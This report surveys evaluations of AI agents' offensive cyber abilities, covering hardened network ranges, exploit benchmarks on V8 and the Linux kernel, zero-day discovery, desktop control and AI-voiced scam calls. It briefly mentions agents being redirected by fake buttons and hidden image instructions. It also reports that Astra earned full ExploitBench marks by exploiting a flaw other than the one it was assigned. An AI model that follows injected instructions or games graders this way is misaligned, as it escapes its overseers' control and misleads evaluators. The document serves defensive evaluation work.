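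AISI notes that these ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. Agents could therefore retry failed steps without consequence, which they couldn't do if a failed login brought someone to investigate.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Corporate systems, management and research each have a separate administrative area. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines automatically checks for signs of attack.

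The most important difference from the earlier ranges is that Zero Energy's designers tried to keep intruders out instead of planting a route for the agent to find. The designers of The Last Ones had planted one, so they knew a solution existed. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the purpose as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a path through such a network by itself. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems, without further guidance.

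| Model | Runs solved | Time | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours; fastest 5 hours 18 minutes | Median $168; fastest run about $50 | Zorz; AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | Median 42.6 hours | Median $429 | Zorz |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run | AISI |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this range is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, and GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper overall because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

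Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) leads with the fastest run, but a typical run took about three times as long. Other coverage compared the five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range, but they spent those months building it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. To compare people with the model, AISI would have to time human attackers on the same network.

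Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about how the services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before. An agent needs some of this ability when there is no planted weakness to recognise. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but failed every attempt here. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

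A long attack exaggerates differences in skill, so a jump from no successes to a perfect score may overstate the improvement. In the 32-step example, raising an agent's reliability per step from 90% to 99% increases the share of attacks it finishes from 3% to 72%. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference. The results are much better evidence that the Astra models can finish this kind of attack than of how much more skilled they are than Sol.

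### The set-up error and other limits

AISI intended the agents to start outside the company's defences and break into its externally reachable machines first. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login credentials, but AISI considered this effectively a start from "assumed compromise", as if an earlier attack had already given them a foothold.

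The 12 successes in 12 runs are therefore evidence of what happens after a break-in, but not of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would break in from outside. A real attacker may get inside by tricking an employee or buying access from another criminal, so security testers often choose to start inside a network. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

Two other features may have made the network easier to attack. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they didn't work well with the virtual machines that make up the range. The systems also lacked security updates released from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Many real companies are at least that far behind, but a company that follows the NCSC's advice on updates wouldn't be. Repeating the test with the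 updates installed and the protections on would show whether the models could still get through.

Other conditions also limited the agents. AISI gave them no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools, and nobody guided them. Four days is also little time to find the best scaffold and prompts for a new model. Zorz writes that AISI expects that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

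AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do on this network, but the results are not a minimum estimate of the danger to real companies. The agents had a head start and faced no defenders, which made their job easier than a real attack might be.

### A different design: CyScenarioBench

AISI's early ranges follow a route their designers laid down, whereas Irregular bases CyScenarioBench on real incidents. Irregular works out what decisions the attackers faced and what constrained them, then records these as an *attack tree*. Each branch is a possible way to reach the goal, with the conditions each step requires. Irregular then builds a new network that requires the same kinds of decisions, so a model can't succeed by remembering a published puzzle or the original incident.

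The benchmark tests a model at three levels. A *task* is a single skill, a *path* is a series of steps along one branch of the tree, and a *campaign* is a full attack with several possible routes and incomplete information. Testers can compare a model's results across levels to find out why it fails. For instance, if a model completed 90% of the tasks but only 20% of the paths, its main weakness would be linking steps. A low score on The Last Ones could come from that weakness or from a single missing skill, and the number of steps completed doesn't distinguish the two.

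CyScenarioBench also has simulated employees, some more trusting of strangers than others, depending on their role, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions. Some scenarios include recordings of meetings. Zero Energy has no users, so an agent that can't find a flaw in the machines can't trick a person instead. The employees make CyScenarioBench more realistic in principle, but a model that fools a simulated receptionist may not fool a real one.

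Irregular keeps its scenarios private to stop models from training on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic the simulated employees and defences are. The company acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a working organisation and that it can measure only coarsely how errors build up over a long attack. The benchmark does not yet properly cover several agents working together. This gap is significant because the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign divided their work among many instances of Claude.

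### From a range to a real company

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run. Whether a criminal could use such a model to break into a given company also depends on several other factors, most of which AISI's test did not examine.

| What has to be true | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can carry out a long attack without human help | Tested | It solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs |
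| The attacker can afford the attempt | Tested for model costs | The median run cost $168 |
| The attacker can get a model that will cooperate | Untested here | AISI switched off the cyber safeguards |
| The agent can get into the network from outside | Untested | The set-up error let it skip this stage |
| The company's network is no harder to attack than Zero Energy | Untested | It depends on the company |
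| The agent can finish before defenders stop it | Untested | Nobody was defending the network |
| Administrative control leads to the harm the attacker wants | Untested | AISI gave the agent a narrower goal |

*Getting the model to cooperate.* The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has its safeguards on, and OpenAI vets people who want broader access for security work. Safeguards can fail, but an attacker would have to bypass them throughout an operation lasting hours, which could be much harder than getting one forbidden answer. The attacker could avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, once one is capable enough.

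Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems, which is unusual today, according to AISI as quoted by Zorz. A larger network takes longer to search but has more places where someone may have made a mistake. It probably also has old, unmaintained systems, which AISI left out of Zero Energy. The comparison may therefore understate the danger to a company with weaker security than Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences.

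The best available evidence on how much a security team could change the result comes from an exercise with human attackers. Teams of authorised intruders sent by CISA broke into two organisations. A water organisation quickly contained them, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). The water organisation's security team isolated all three compromised machines within 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*.

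GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy lasted about 16 times as long as that. If an agent set off an alarm early on and the defenders were equally quick, it would have almost no chance of finishing the attack from its first foothold. An agent might avoid the alarm, but AISI's test can't show whether it would. A network with quick defenders can still be insecure. When CISA's team resumed the exercise from an assumed breach, it still found routes to privileged systems through badly managed accounts and cloud settings.

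If evaluators add active defenders to their ranges, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend, they should also vary how quickly those defenders respond. The same model could have very different success rates against a team that answers every alert in 20 minutes and a team that reads alerts the next morning.

AISI's result leaves open whether the agents could keep their access or cause real damage. After gaining administrative control, a spy still has to find the valuable documents and get them out, and a saboteur may need to stay in the network until the right moment to shut systems down. This is probably the least reassuring gap, however, because an administrator can already read or change most of what is on the network.

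An attacker with thousands of possible targets needs only a few of them to be vulnerable, even though any one company can take some comfort from these open questions. To use invented numbers, if an agent got a foothold in 10% of the companies it attacked and completed the attack before anyone stopped it in 20% of those, it would succeed against 2% of the companies, or 20 out of 1,000. If each attempt cost $168, the attacker would spend about $8,400 on model use per victim, and a single ransom could be many times that amount.

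Both percentages in that example are guesses. The next version of Zero Energy can help replace the first with a measurement, because some runs will start outside the network. Measuring the second will require a range that people or automated systems actively defend.

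## Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software

The agents that solved Zero Energy attacked a network that AISI had built for the test. A more serious ability would be to find a flaw that nobody knows about in a product that millions of people use, such as a web browser, and build an attack on it. News reports often treat this as one skill, but it involves at least four abilities, which researchers test in different ways:

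1. Recognising a known flaw. Testers describe a published flaw, and the model has to write an input that sets it off, usually by crashing the program. A benchmark called CyberGym has 1,507 tasks of this kind. A crash proves that the flaw exists, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it.
2. Exploiting a known flaw. The model has to turn the crash into control of the program. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test this. Because the testers supply the flaw, a success doesn't show that the model would have noticed it unaided.
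3. Finding a new flaw. The model gets current software and no hint about where to look, as in many of the challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber. A new flaw can still be useless to an attacker, for example if real installations never run the faulty code.
4. Combining several flaws into a full compromise of a hardened target. Well-protected software has layers of defence. An attacker may need one flaw to take over part of a browser and another to escape its sandbox, the walled-off area that limits what that part can reach. OpenAI tested this on a browser and an operating system. A success shows that a model can do it, but not how often it would work on other targets.

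BountyBench, from Stanford AI Lab, similarly has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw. It uses 40 flaws that had earned their finders between $10 and $30,485.

### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get after they reach a known flaw. It used 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. Each model received the faulty source code, a short description of the flaw, and the repair, which shows where the flaw was. It had three attempts per flaw, each limited to 300 turns (a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool). V8's normal defences were on.

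Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 steps in five tiers, from running the faulty code to making V8 run any code the attacker chooses. For each tier, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which any of their nine models reached that tier at least once.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Set off the flaw | Partial control inside the sandbox | Partial control outside it | Ran code of its choice |
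|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 would have scored about two-thirds as high as Mythos Preview on a test that counted only triggered flaws, and zero on a test that counted only complete exploits. GPT-5.5 completed an exploit for one flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

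More turns might not have helped the weaker models much. Their failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, so Lee and Brumley think the models' reasoning held them back more than the turn limit did. Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 on average. At that price, three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

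An exploit that passes this test may still fail in a real attack, because the attacker may not know exactly which version the victim is running and may have to get past security software. Lee and Brumley didn't test either condition, and they warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software in less detail. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent is given an input that triggers the flaw and has to run code that it shouldn't be permitted to run. It gets one two-hour attempt, with the standard defences turned off. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the flaw it was given.

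Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), although GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12. Some of the failures were probably unavoidable, because nobody had checked that every flaw could be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% probably could, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

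The agents often broke in through a different flaw from the one they were given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 did it 90 times, but Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, it concluded that the given flaw was useless and looked for another. This is some evidence that the agents could find flaws as well as exploit them. But the software was out of date, so the agents may have learned about some of the other flaws in training.

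Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on. The number of working exploits fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5. Some of the fall could be luck, but repeated runs in METR's data usually ended the same way, so the defences probably account for most of it.

By September, scores on ExploitGym had risen a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, again with defences off by default. These scores aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%, because OpenAI set no time limit and used an updated version of the benchmark with 869 flaws. If only about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, Astra has already reached roughly two-thirds of the maximum possible score.

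### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the answers or large parts of them. This is hard to avoid with known flaws, because researchers publish the fixes, detailed explanations and sometimes complete exploits. A model that succeeds may have worked out the attack or reproduced it from its training data, and it may well have done some of both.

Lee and Brumley designed their grader to change the conditions in memory between rounds, so that an exploit with fixed values copied from a public explanation fails. They found 429 submissions with such values, and none earned credit. This design doesn't stop a model from using a general technique it remembers, but human experts do that too.

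There is also evidence that Mythos Preview did original work. For one flaw, it built an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the published exploits depended on chance. No public source described the plan it used. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee as saying that he had discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and that they had rejected it as too complex.

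GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the scores. In one task it describes, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given. It then recalled a different published flaw, also present in the old version of V8 being tested, and used that one to run its own code. The attempt received full marks because ExploitBench's grader checks what an exploit achieves, not which flaw it uses.

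The flaw Astra failed to exploit in this task was the one for which Mythos Preview had built its unusually reliable exploit. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean Astra is better than Mythos Preview at exploiting every flaw in the set.

OpenAI responded by building a new version with 20 serious V8 flaws from 13 Chrome releases. All of them became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and Sol scored 5.5%. Sol's score is too low because it often reached the 300-turn limit, and with fewer limits it scored 11.5%.

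The 61-point gap between Astra's scores on the old and fresh sets can't all be attributed to memory, because the scores are calculated differently. The old score takes the best of five attempts and gives marks for partial progress, whereas the new one measures how often the model achieves full code execution through the specified flaw. Some of the 20 flaws may also be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Comparing the models is more informative. Astra's score was only 1.3 times Sol's on the old set, but more than three times Sol's better result on the fresh one. Most of this difference didn't show on the old benchmark because scores were close to the maximum.

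While working on the fresh set, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Nobody had published these flaws, so Astra can't have learned them from a write-up, which makes finding them better evidence of original work than any score on known flaws. However, OpenAI wasn't measuring how often Astra makes such discoveries.

Training data collected after August 2026 may include descriptions of these 20 flaws, so OpenAI will need new ones to test any model trained on it. Another solution is to keep the tests private, as Irregular does with the short tasks in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which it designs to avoid overlap with public challenges.

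### The expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI also ran a test called Sandbox Bench, in which a model has to break out of software similar to some that the company uses internally. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. All but one of the flaws involved are zero-days, so nearly all of Astra's successes must have required it to find something new. OpenAI notes that each program sits behind further barriers, so breaking one is not a full compromise.

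To test for a full compromise, OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating system kernel, and to turn them into a working attack. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the problem). The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because in most AI-assisted research of this kind, a specialist points the agent to a promising part of the program and stops it from following dead ends.

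| Target | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, build lacking some of the usual protections | Ran code outside the browser's sandbox | 29 hours |
| Same browser, official stable release | Adapted the attack successfully | A further 12 hours |
| Operating system | Gained full administrative control from an ordinary user's account | Within 12 hours |

The experts established only after Astra's first success that the browser build lacked some protections. They then asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release. This was a small human contribution, since they told Astra that the job wasn't finished but not how to finish it. The attack on the operating system starts from an account on the machine, so an intruder would first need to get access to one some other way.

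These are the strongest published results on combining new flaws into a full compromise, but they don't give a success rate. OpenAI reports two targets, which its staff chose, and doesn't say how many attempts they made. The same result could have come from a model that succeeds on nine in ten hardened products or one that succeeds on two in ten. Astra also had the source code, which anyone can get for open-source software but an attacker on a closed product normally wouldn't have.

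### FrontierCyber

A larger set of targets, chosen in advance by someone other than the developer, would give a better estimate of the success rate. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes such a benchmark. It tests models on real products, including phones, routers, databases, hosted services and common file-reading software, with no planted flaws and no directions on where to look.

For each challenge, Irregular fixes the system, the goal (such as reading a protected file) and the model's starting position, including its tools and budget. The model chooses how to attack and proves success by retrieving a hidden value that it can see only if the attack has worked. The fixed setup makes runs repeatable, unlike an ordinary hunt for zero-days, where the result depends partly on which program the researcher happens to pick.

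Real products change, so Irregular tests against a dated snapshot of the whole benchmark. It compares two models only if they attempt the same snapshot at the same time. Otherwise, a model tested later might benefit from flaws and techniques that became public in between. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately because they test exploitation rather than discovery.

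GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), according to Irregular's assessment. Irregular had sorted the challenges into four levels by expected difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Because the challenges have no planted flaw, Irregular can't know in advance how difficult each one is, so it estimates from features such as the programming language and how closely other researchers have already examined the code. The overall increase from 34 to 86 is more reliable than the pattern across the first three levels.

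The Elite level does seem to be different. It has only seven challenges, so a model with a true success rate as high as 35% would still fail all seven about one time in 20. But if Elite challenges were no harder for Astra than Hard ones, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of failing all seven would be

$$(1-0.39)^7 \approx 3\%$$

So Astra has probably reached a real barrier there, though seven failures can't show how far beyond its ability these challenges are.

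Irregular describes three of Astra's discoveries in general terms. In a widely used open-source database, Astra found a flaw that let it run commands with the database server's privileges. In a common browser, Astra took control of the process that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them.

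These three discoveries differ a lot in severity, but a count of zero-days would treat them as equal. The browser case also differs from OpenAI's own browser test, in which Astra escaped the sandbox.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to contradict OpenAI's results. Both may be right, since Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access, up to 64 subagents and more than a day on one target. OpenAI is also withholding the exact configurations to protect users who haven't installed the patches, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies mean the same thing by "hardened".

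CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's other two tests, covers long, multi-stage attacks. Astra's average success rate on it was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 36.7% in June, according to figures that Epoch AI collected and confirmed as comparable.

Irregular's short tasks, called Atomic Challenges, each test a narrower skill. Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once, with these average success rates:

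| Type of short task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved all the short, well-defined vulnerability tasks but only 38% of the challenges on real products. A company that looked only at the short tasks would see no room for improvement. The lack of progress on evasion is better news for defenders, since it suggests that a model can get much better at breaking into systems without a similar gain in its ability to avoid detection.

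### Were older models already good at finding flaws?

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Some security experts doubted this, and Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. The main disagreement was over whether older models could already do much the same, in which case keeping the new one from the public would do little to protect anyone.

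Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that Anthropic was clearly right about exploiting flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The rise may reflect a better model, more searching, or both, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with their existing tools.

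Epoch AI cites two pieces of evidence that older models were already good at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced than the tools they had used before.

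Neither case settles the question. Recognising a flaw someone else has already found is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code, so there may have been little left for any model to find. Mythos Preview was rated as highly as elite human researchers by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which was one of the partners that received free credits.

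Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws did give it one practical advantage in finding them. A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real and show how serious it is. Both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noticed how few false alarms there were. Fewer false alarms can spare skilled staff much of the sorting that AISI's search of its own cloud systems required.

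A test on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, also supports Anthropic's claims. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic gave models 12 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. The models had to find each flaw themselves. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12, within eight tries each. It stole $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next best model. But 12 contracts is a small sample, and a few valuable ones account for much of the difference in money.

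Results since June suggest that newer models do improve the search for flaws. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed in the same set of products. Irregular also estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token, so higher spending doesn't explain the difference.

People may also contribute less than they did in the spring. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users found results still depended on people to direct the models and check their work. In OpenAI's tests a few months later, Astra still needed experts to check its work, but it found and combined the flaws without ideas from them.

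But these results compare Astra with Sol, so they don't show that Mythos Preview was a large improvement over earlier models. Most also count only completed exploits, so a model that found a flaw but couldn't exploit it would score the same as one that found nothing. To measure the gain in finding flaws alone, testers could give an older and a newer model the same software and budget, and count the real flaws each reports, whether or not it can exploit them.

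## What images, screens and speech add

In the tests described so far, agents mostly read code and typed commands. A *multimodal* model can also take in or produce images or sound, which could let an attacker reach programs and people that a command line can't. Researchers have measured how well such models operate a desktop and how people respond to synthetic voices. No published study appears to show how much desktop control or synthetic speech adds to an attack on a network.

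### Three separate abilities

A model can have any of these abilities without the others:

| Ability | What the agent does | Security work that is hard to reach by text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading images | Takes in a photo, diagram or scanned document and answers in text | Information that exists only as a picture |
| Operating a screen | Looks at screenshots, moves the mouse and types | Programs without a command line; visual control panels |
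| Speaking in real time | Listens and answers aloud, fast enough to hold a conversation | Telephone contact with staff |

A screen agent runs the loop described at the start of this report, with a picture as the observation. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast such agents work, the agent receives a 1920-by-1080-pixel screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click at a particular pixel. An agent that can describe a picture perfectly may still fail if it clicks in the wrong place or doesn't notice what its click changed.

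An agent can also operate many graphical programs without seeing the screen. Applications often supply an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of their buttons and fields that blind people's screen readers use, and an agent can use it to press a button by name. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hybrid Computer Use* that this list can be incomplete, because its contents depend on the application and anything the application draws for itself, such as the controls in a custom panel, can be missing.

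An agent's ability to speak can come from its scaffold rather than its model. A text-only model can hold a phone call if the scaffold connects it to separate programs that transcribe the other person's words and read the model's replies aloud. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals already use a phishing kit that conducts whole calls this way.

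### How well agents operate a desktop

The standard test is OSWorld, a set of 369 everyday tasks on a Linux desktop. When it appeared in 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. By July 2026 the leading agents exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

Those tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, fully completed only 20.6% of them. It failed because it lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived halfway through and skipped checks, and seldom because it couldn't work the controls. These mistakes would also ruin a long attack typed at a command line. By October, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had raised the best result to 35.19%, using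 Claude Opus 5 on a later release of the benchmark.

These scores don't measure vision alone, since many of the agents can also write code or type commands. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested what vision contributes by removing it from a GPT-5.4 agent on the original OSWorld. The agent scored 65.59% when it could use code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. Without the screenshots and mouse, it scored 66.08%, a difference within the normal variation between runs, but it needed about 12% more steps. Removing the accessibility tree instead lowered the score by 2.8 points.

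*WebForge* (2026), however, found that screenshots helped on web tasks. When the models were given only the underlying structure of each page, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 75.9% to 59.2% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 67.1% to 51.2%.

The most likely explanation is that more of the information in WebForge's tasks appears only in images, while in OSWorld an agent can often edit a file directly without looking at the program. Removing the screen might also have hurt Claude Opus 5.5 much more than GPT-5.4, because when given the same choice of desktop tools, Claude used the screen for 94% of its desktop calls and GPT-5.4 for about 20%. Neither study shows how much of an intruder's work depends on images.

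### Security tasks that involve a screen

*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 36 CTF puzzles about web applications, eight of them from Cybench. The agents worked on a graphical desktop with ordinary security tools and had 30 steps per puzzle. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four (11.1%). The study did not compare the models with people.

Ren and colleagues also varied what the agents saw: a plain screenshot, a screenshot with the accessibility tree, or a screenshot divided into marked regions. They found no significant difference and concluded that perception was not the main bottleneck. The scores support this only weakly, because the six models together solved just 7, 7 and 6 puzzles out of 216 attempts in the three formats, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate. The run records support it better, since agents generally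 read the pages correctly and noticed useful clues but then failed to turn them into a plan.

Every format in HackWorld included a screenshot, so its results can't show how the same agents would have done with text alone. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025, before the large improvements in hacking ability.

Websites use visual puzzles to keep automated programs out. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models on ten types of these puzzles. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%. Opus scored above 96% on eight types but only 55.5% and 63% on the other two. The models did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the benchmark also checked the actions behind each answer.

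*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and every agent scored far lower. The two studies used different puzzles, so Opus's 90% doesn't show that it has nearly caught up with people. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a simple picture puzzle still keeps out the best agents.

In image tests reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the model forbidden requests that combined text and pictures, and measured how often its answers were safe. A high score means that adding a picture seldom gets the model to help with something harmful. The score isn't evidence about whether a model that can process images is a better attacker.

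Seeing the screen can even make an agent easier to mislead, because it exposes the agent to tricks such as fake buttons. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) tests whether fake buttons, forged system messages and instructions hidden in images can redirect an agent.

### Voices, and the people who hear them

Measuring attacks that target people requires human participants. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults, who read transcripts of scam calls or heard recordings, some with AI voices and others with human ones. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply, and as many as 36% said so when the caller posed as a relative in distress. Listeners rated the best synthetic voices about as highly as the human ones.

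Heiding and colleagues see the main danger as cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. They estimate that scam calls made by people earning US wages lose money, while several of the AI voice models could already make a profit.

The survey measured voices and scripts more than conversation. Respondents couldn't raise objections with a recording, and they had nothing to lose by answering "maybe". Live calls are a better test. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system phoned participants, and those in the successful calls later rated the voice as more realistic. But being deceived may have led them to rate the voice more generously, so this doesn't prove that realism caused the success. About 35% of participants found the voice mostly or completely artificial, and speech software has improved since.

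*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell synthetic voices from human ones by playing 16 short scam openings to 22 listeners. Half the clips were synthetic, and human speakers read the same scripts for the other half. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. A score that far below chance suggests that the cues they relied on, such as pauses and filler words, misled them. However, the clips used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. In a study described in Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, warnings made people more cautious but no better at telling which voices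 were real.

None of these experiments shows how much a voice adds to a written message. In a Reuters test, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on phishing emails that chatbots had written. The gap between that figure and 16.5% doesn't measure the effect of speech, because the participants and scams were different, and Reuters counted real clicks while Heiding and colleagues counted stated intentions.

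AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the largest government study of AI and fraud, covers only text. AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. It scored 88.5% of the responses low on whether a criminal could use them directly. Many of those were refusals, so the figure reflects the models' safeguards as well as their ability. AISI notes that images, audio and video may help criminals more or less than text does, but it didn't measure this. Its RealityTest benchmark, released in June 2026, covers speech but tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

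### The same attack, with and without the senses

Suppose one model attacks the same company network twice. The first time, it has a command line and can write to staff. The second time, it also has a screen and a telephone. If it gets further the second time, is that because of the added senses?

They do only if nothing else changed. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) uses this kind of design for ordinary software, holding the task, the agent and the scoring fixed while varying the interface. Call the success rate with text alone $p_0$, with a screen added $p_S$, with a voice added $p_V$, and with both $p_{SV}$. The contribution of the two senses together is

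$$p_{SV} - p_0$$

The model's knowledge of hacking affects both rates, so it can't explain the difference between them. Comparing a new multimodal model with an older text-only one wouldn't rule out such explanations, because the new model is probably better in other ways too. Measuring $p_S$ and $p_V$ separately would show which sense helped. It would also show whether the senses help each other. For example, an agent may be able to follow a caller's directions only if it can see the screen the caller is describing.

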